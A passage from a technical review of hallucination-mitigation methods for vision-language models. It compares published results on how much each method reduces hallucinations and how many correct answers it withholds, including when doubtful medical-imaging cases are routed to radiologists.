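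The unnecessary refusal came from the instruction. The gate alone declined no answerable questions, but it let through 70% of the answers to questions whose sources contradicted each other. The models picked one source and stuck to it, which made their answers look well supported. Combining the gate with the instruction caught these errors but kept the unnecessary refusal. Hintsanen suggests letting a very low support deficit override a refusal.

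A second test used 100 questions with no source text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers, but this test can't show how many of the blocked answers were correct.

### Intervening only when there is a conflict

A mitigation method can lose fewer correct answers by leaving most answers unchanged. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with a false premise, such as one about the colour of a cat when the photograph shows only a dog. Its method, MACI, acts on attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input.

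To find out what each head does, the researchers ran a model on a misleading question and a neutral question about the same image. They copied one head's activity from the neutral run into the misleading run and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the false answer. Some heads pushed the model towards the false premise and others pushed against it. MACI uses the second group to detect a conflict and switches off the first group only when it finds one.

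The table shows the results for false-premise questions and for matching questions without a false premise. The last column gives the share of questions that must contain a false premise before MACI prevents more hallucinations than correct answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate, false premise | Accuracy, no false premise | Correct answers lost, at least | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
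| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% | 0.6% | 9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% | 3% | 9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% | 10% | 26% |

For the two Qwen models, this is good evidence that a method can reduce hallucinations with very little loss of correct answers. VCD, which intervenes on every question, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination rate to 25.1%, but accuracy on the ordinary questions fell to 69.1%, a loss of at least 12% of the correct answers. MACI is less attractive for InternVL3 and LLaVA. If 5% of users' questions contained a false premise, InternVL3 would lose about four correct answers for each hallucination prevented.

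Other recent systems also use disagreement to decide whether to correct a model or how strongly. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) compares a model's predictions from the image alone and from the text alone, and corrects more strongly when they differ. *CAD* (2026), a method for models that process sound and video, does not intervene if the answers from sound alone, video alone, and both together agree. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026) also makes corrections only when there is a disagreement.

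These rules leave an answer alone when there is agreement, whereas the image-absent probe treats agreement as a warning sign. A conflict rule would leave alone a diagnosis that the wording of the question also suggests, whether it is correct or fabricated, so it can't replace a probe when the concern is that the model ignored the scan.

### A method that reports no loss of general performance

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, argue that the loss in performance is avoidable. Their method, MPD, compares a model's internal representations of faithful and invented descriptions and isolates the part found only in the invented ones. It then removes this part from only the weights most closely aligned with it. They report that MPD reduced hallucinations by 23.4% and kept 97.4% of general capability, so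 there was still a small loss, contrary to the title.

The paper's main CHAIR results include BLEU but not object recall. BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions, so a caption can score well while leaving out real objects. The AMBER results are more useful here.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.2% → 45.7% | 65.2% → 63.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 41.8% → 38.5% | 53.5% → 53.4% |
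| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.4% → 25.1% | 50.5% → 51.2% |

MPD produced one large gain, with MiniGPT-4, but the model also mentioned about 3% fewer real objects. Where coverage held steady, the gains were small. On POPE's random subset, mPLUG-Owl2 correctly confirmed 91.6% of the objects that were present, up from 89.1%, and its overall accuracy also rose, a result that caution alone would not produce.

One table contradicts the claim of no loss. On HallusionBench, mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy falls from 47.3% to 37.3% after the edit. The edited model's scores are probably a copying error, because they are identical to MiniGPT-4's on all five measures.

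The two studies also disagree about VCD, so test settings can matter as much as the mitigation method. With LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, Zhu and colleagues found that VCD lowered the hallucination rate from 26.4% to 25.3%, while Fazli and colleagues found that it raised the rate from 31.3% to 44.0%.

### Looking again before declining

When an answer is uncertain, a system can also collect more evidence. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) tested plain abstention on the older model BLIP2, using a confidence threshold meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. BLIP2 then answered about 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a test of everyday reasoning about images, and the threshold discarded 94% of its correct answers.

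ReCoVERR starts with a caption and a list of detected objects. A language model then generates follow-up questions about the image, which BLIP2 answers. ReCoVERR keeps the confident answers that are relevant to the original question, and releases the original answer if this evidence supports it. The share of correct answers that the system kept rose from 6% to 37%, but the error rate reached 14.3%, above the 10% limit. With only the captions and object lists, the system kept 33.5%, so the follow-up questions added little here.

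With LLaVA-1.5 and a 20% limit on the error rate, ReCoVERR raised the share of correct answers kept from 69.9% to 81.9%. The overall error rate was 19.5%, but the published figures imply that about a third of the extra answers it released were wrong. The overall rate can obscure this because it includes the original answers, which were more accurate.

A successor from 2026 combines further looking with a form of the counterfactual probe. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, score each claim about an image by how much less probable it becomes when a black image replaces the original:

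Score = average log-probability of the claim's words with the image − the same average with a black image

They tested this score with LLaVA-1.5 on 1,440 claims about whether an object was present, half of them true. To keep false claims below 5% of those released, the filter had to withhold 82% of all claims, including about 66% of the true ones. With a 20% limit, it withheld about 36% of the true claims. These false suppression rates come from a blank-image probe with a graded score, so grading the comparison does not by itself prevent the loss of true claims.

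The score also fails for some kinds of claim, such as those about left-right position. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, blacking out the photograph lowers the probabilities of "left of" and "right of" about equally. The score ranked a true claim of this kind above a false one only 57% of the time. Mirroring the photograph instead, which makes the true claim false, raised this to 77%. Turning photographs upside down to test "above" and "below" did no better than chance, probably because upside-down pictures are unnatural inputs for the model.

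For borderline claims, BCEA, a system by Xu and colleagues, zooms in on five parts of the image and uses the highest score. This can also raise the scores of false claims, because one of the five crops may resemble the missing object. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in all 300 trials. The researchers therefore set a new threshold using the scores after zooming, which restores a statistical guarantee for new claims drawn from the same source.

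With this guarantee and a 10% limit, BCEA released 32% of the claims in a larger test, compared with 23% without zooming. With a 5% limit, it released only 6%, compared with 14% without zooming, because choosing among more settings requires a stricter correction.

The researchers also applied BCEA to object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's own captions. About 79% of these mentions were true. With false claims limited to 10% of those released, BCEA released 34% of the mentions, up from 24%, so it still withheld at least 57% of the true ones. The guarantee doesn't limit how many true claims the system withholds.

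A stronger model can reduce the loss much further. In *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), a model returns the parts of the image it zoomed in on. A small second model then judges whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the right place and whether they support the answer. The method requires no access to the first model's weights, so an orchestrator could use it with commercial models.

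On V\* Bench, a test of small details in large photographs, SIEVES let OpenAI's o3 answer 23.1% of questions at a 5% error rate, compared with 1.7% for the best alternative. But o3 had answered 85.9% of all questions correctly, so SIEVES withheld about 73% of its correct answers. Gemini-3-Pro was right 94.3% of the time, and SIEVES withheld only about 4% of its correct answers at the same error rate. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, where Gemini-3-Pro was right 63.2% of the time, SIEVES withheld at least 81% of its correct answers.

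*ZoomLynx* (2026) trains a model to zoom in only when a question requires it, to try another crop if the first misses the relevant detail, and to decline to answer when the image cannot support an answer.

### Passing doubtful cases on

A system doesn't have to lose a correct answer if it passes a doubtful case to someone who can read the image, but the outcome depends on who or what receives the case. In *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) pass cases from a single query to a longer pipeline that runs the same model in four stages to list findings, propose diagnoses, filter out implausible ones and choose a final answer.

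In one test with the medical model CheXagent, a single query identified at least one correct finding in 20 of 25 abnormal X-rays, while the pipeline did so in only 3. But the pipeline labelled every normal X-ray correctly, so the share of all 50 cases with exactly the right labels rose from 46% to 50%, even though the pipeline missed nearly all the disease.

On another set of 50 X-rays, the pipeline helped MedGemma-27B find something correct in 14 of 25 abnormal cases, up from 5. A router that chose well between the single query and the pipeline could therefore be useful, but the study does not yet provide one. Its best rule sends a case to the pipeline when the first answer shares no label with the correct answer, which would be unknown for a new patient. A trained router barely improved on the single query, and it too used information about whether the first answer was correct.

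Routing cases to people has a longer history in medical imaging. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites a mammography system that handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to radiologists. It also cites audits of medical vision-language models in which the average stated confidence in wrong answers was 82% to 97%. A router that relied on stated confidence would fail to send many of those errors to radiologists, so a counterfactual probe might be a better signal for routing.

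If a blank-image filter worked as it did for Xu and colleagues at the 5% limit, a radiologist would have to check about 820 of every 1,000 claims. About 330 of those would be true claims that the filter had wrongly withheld.
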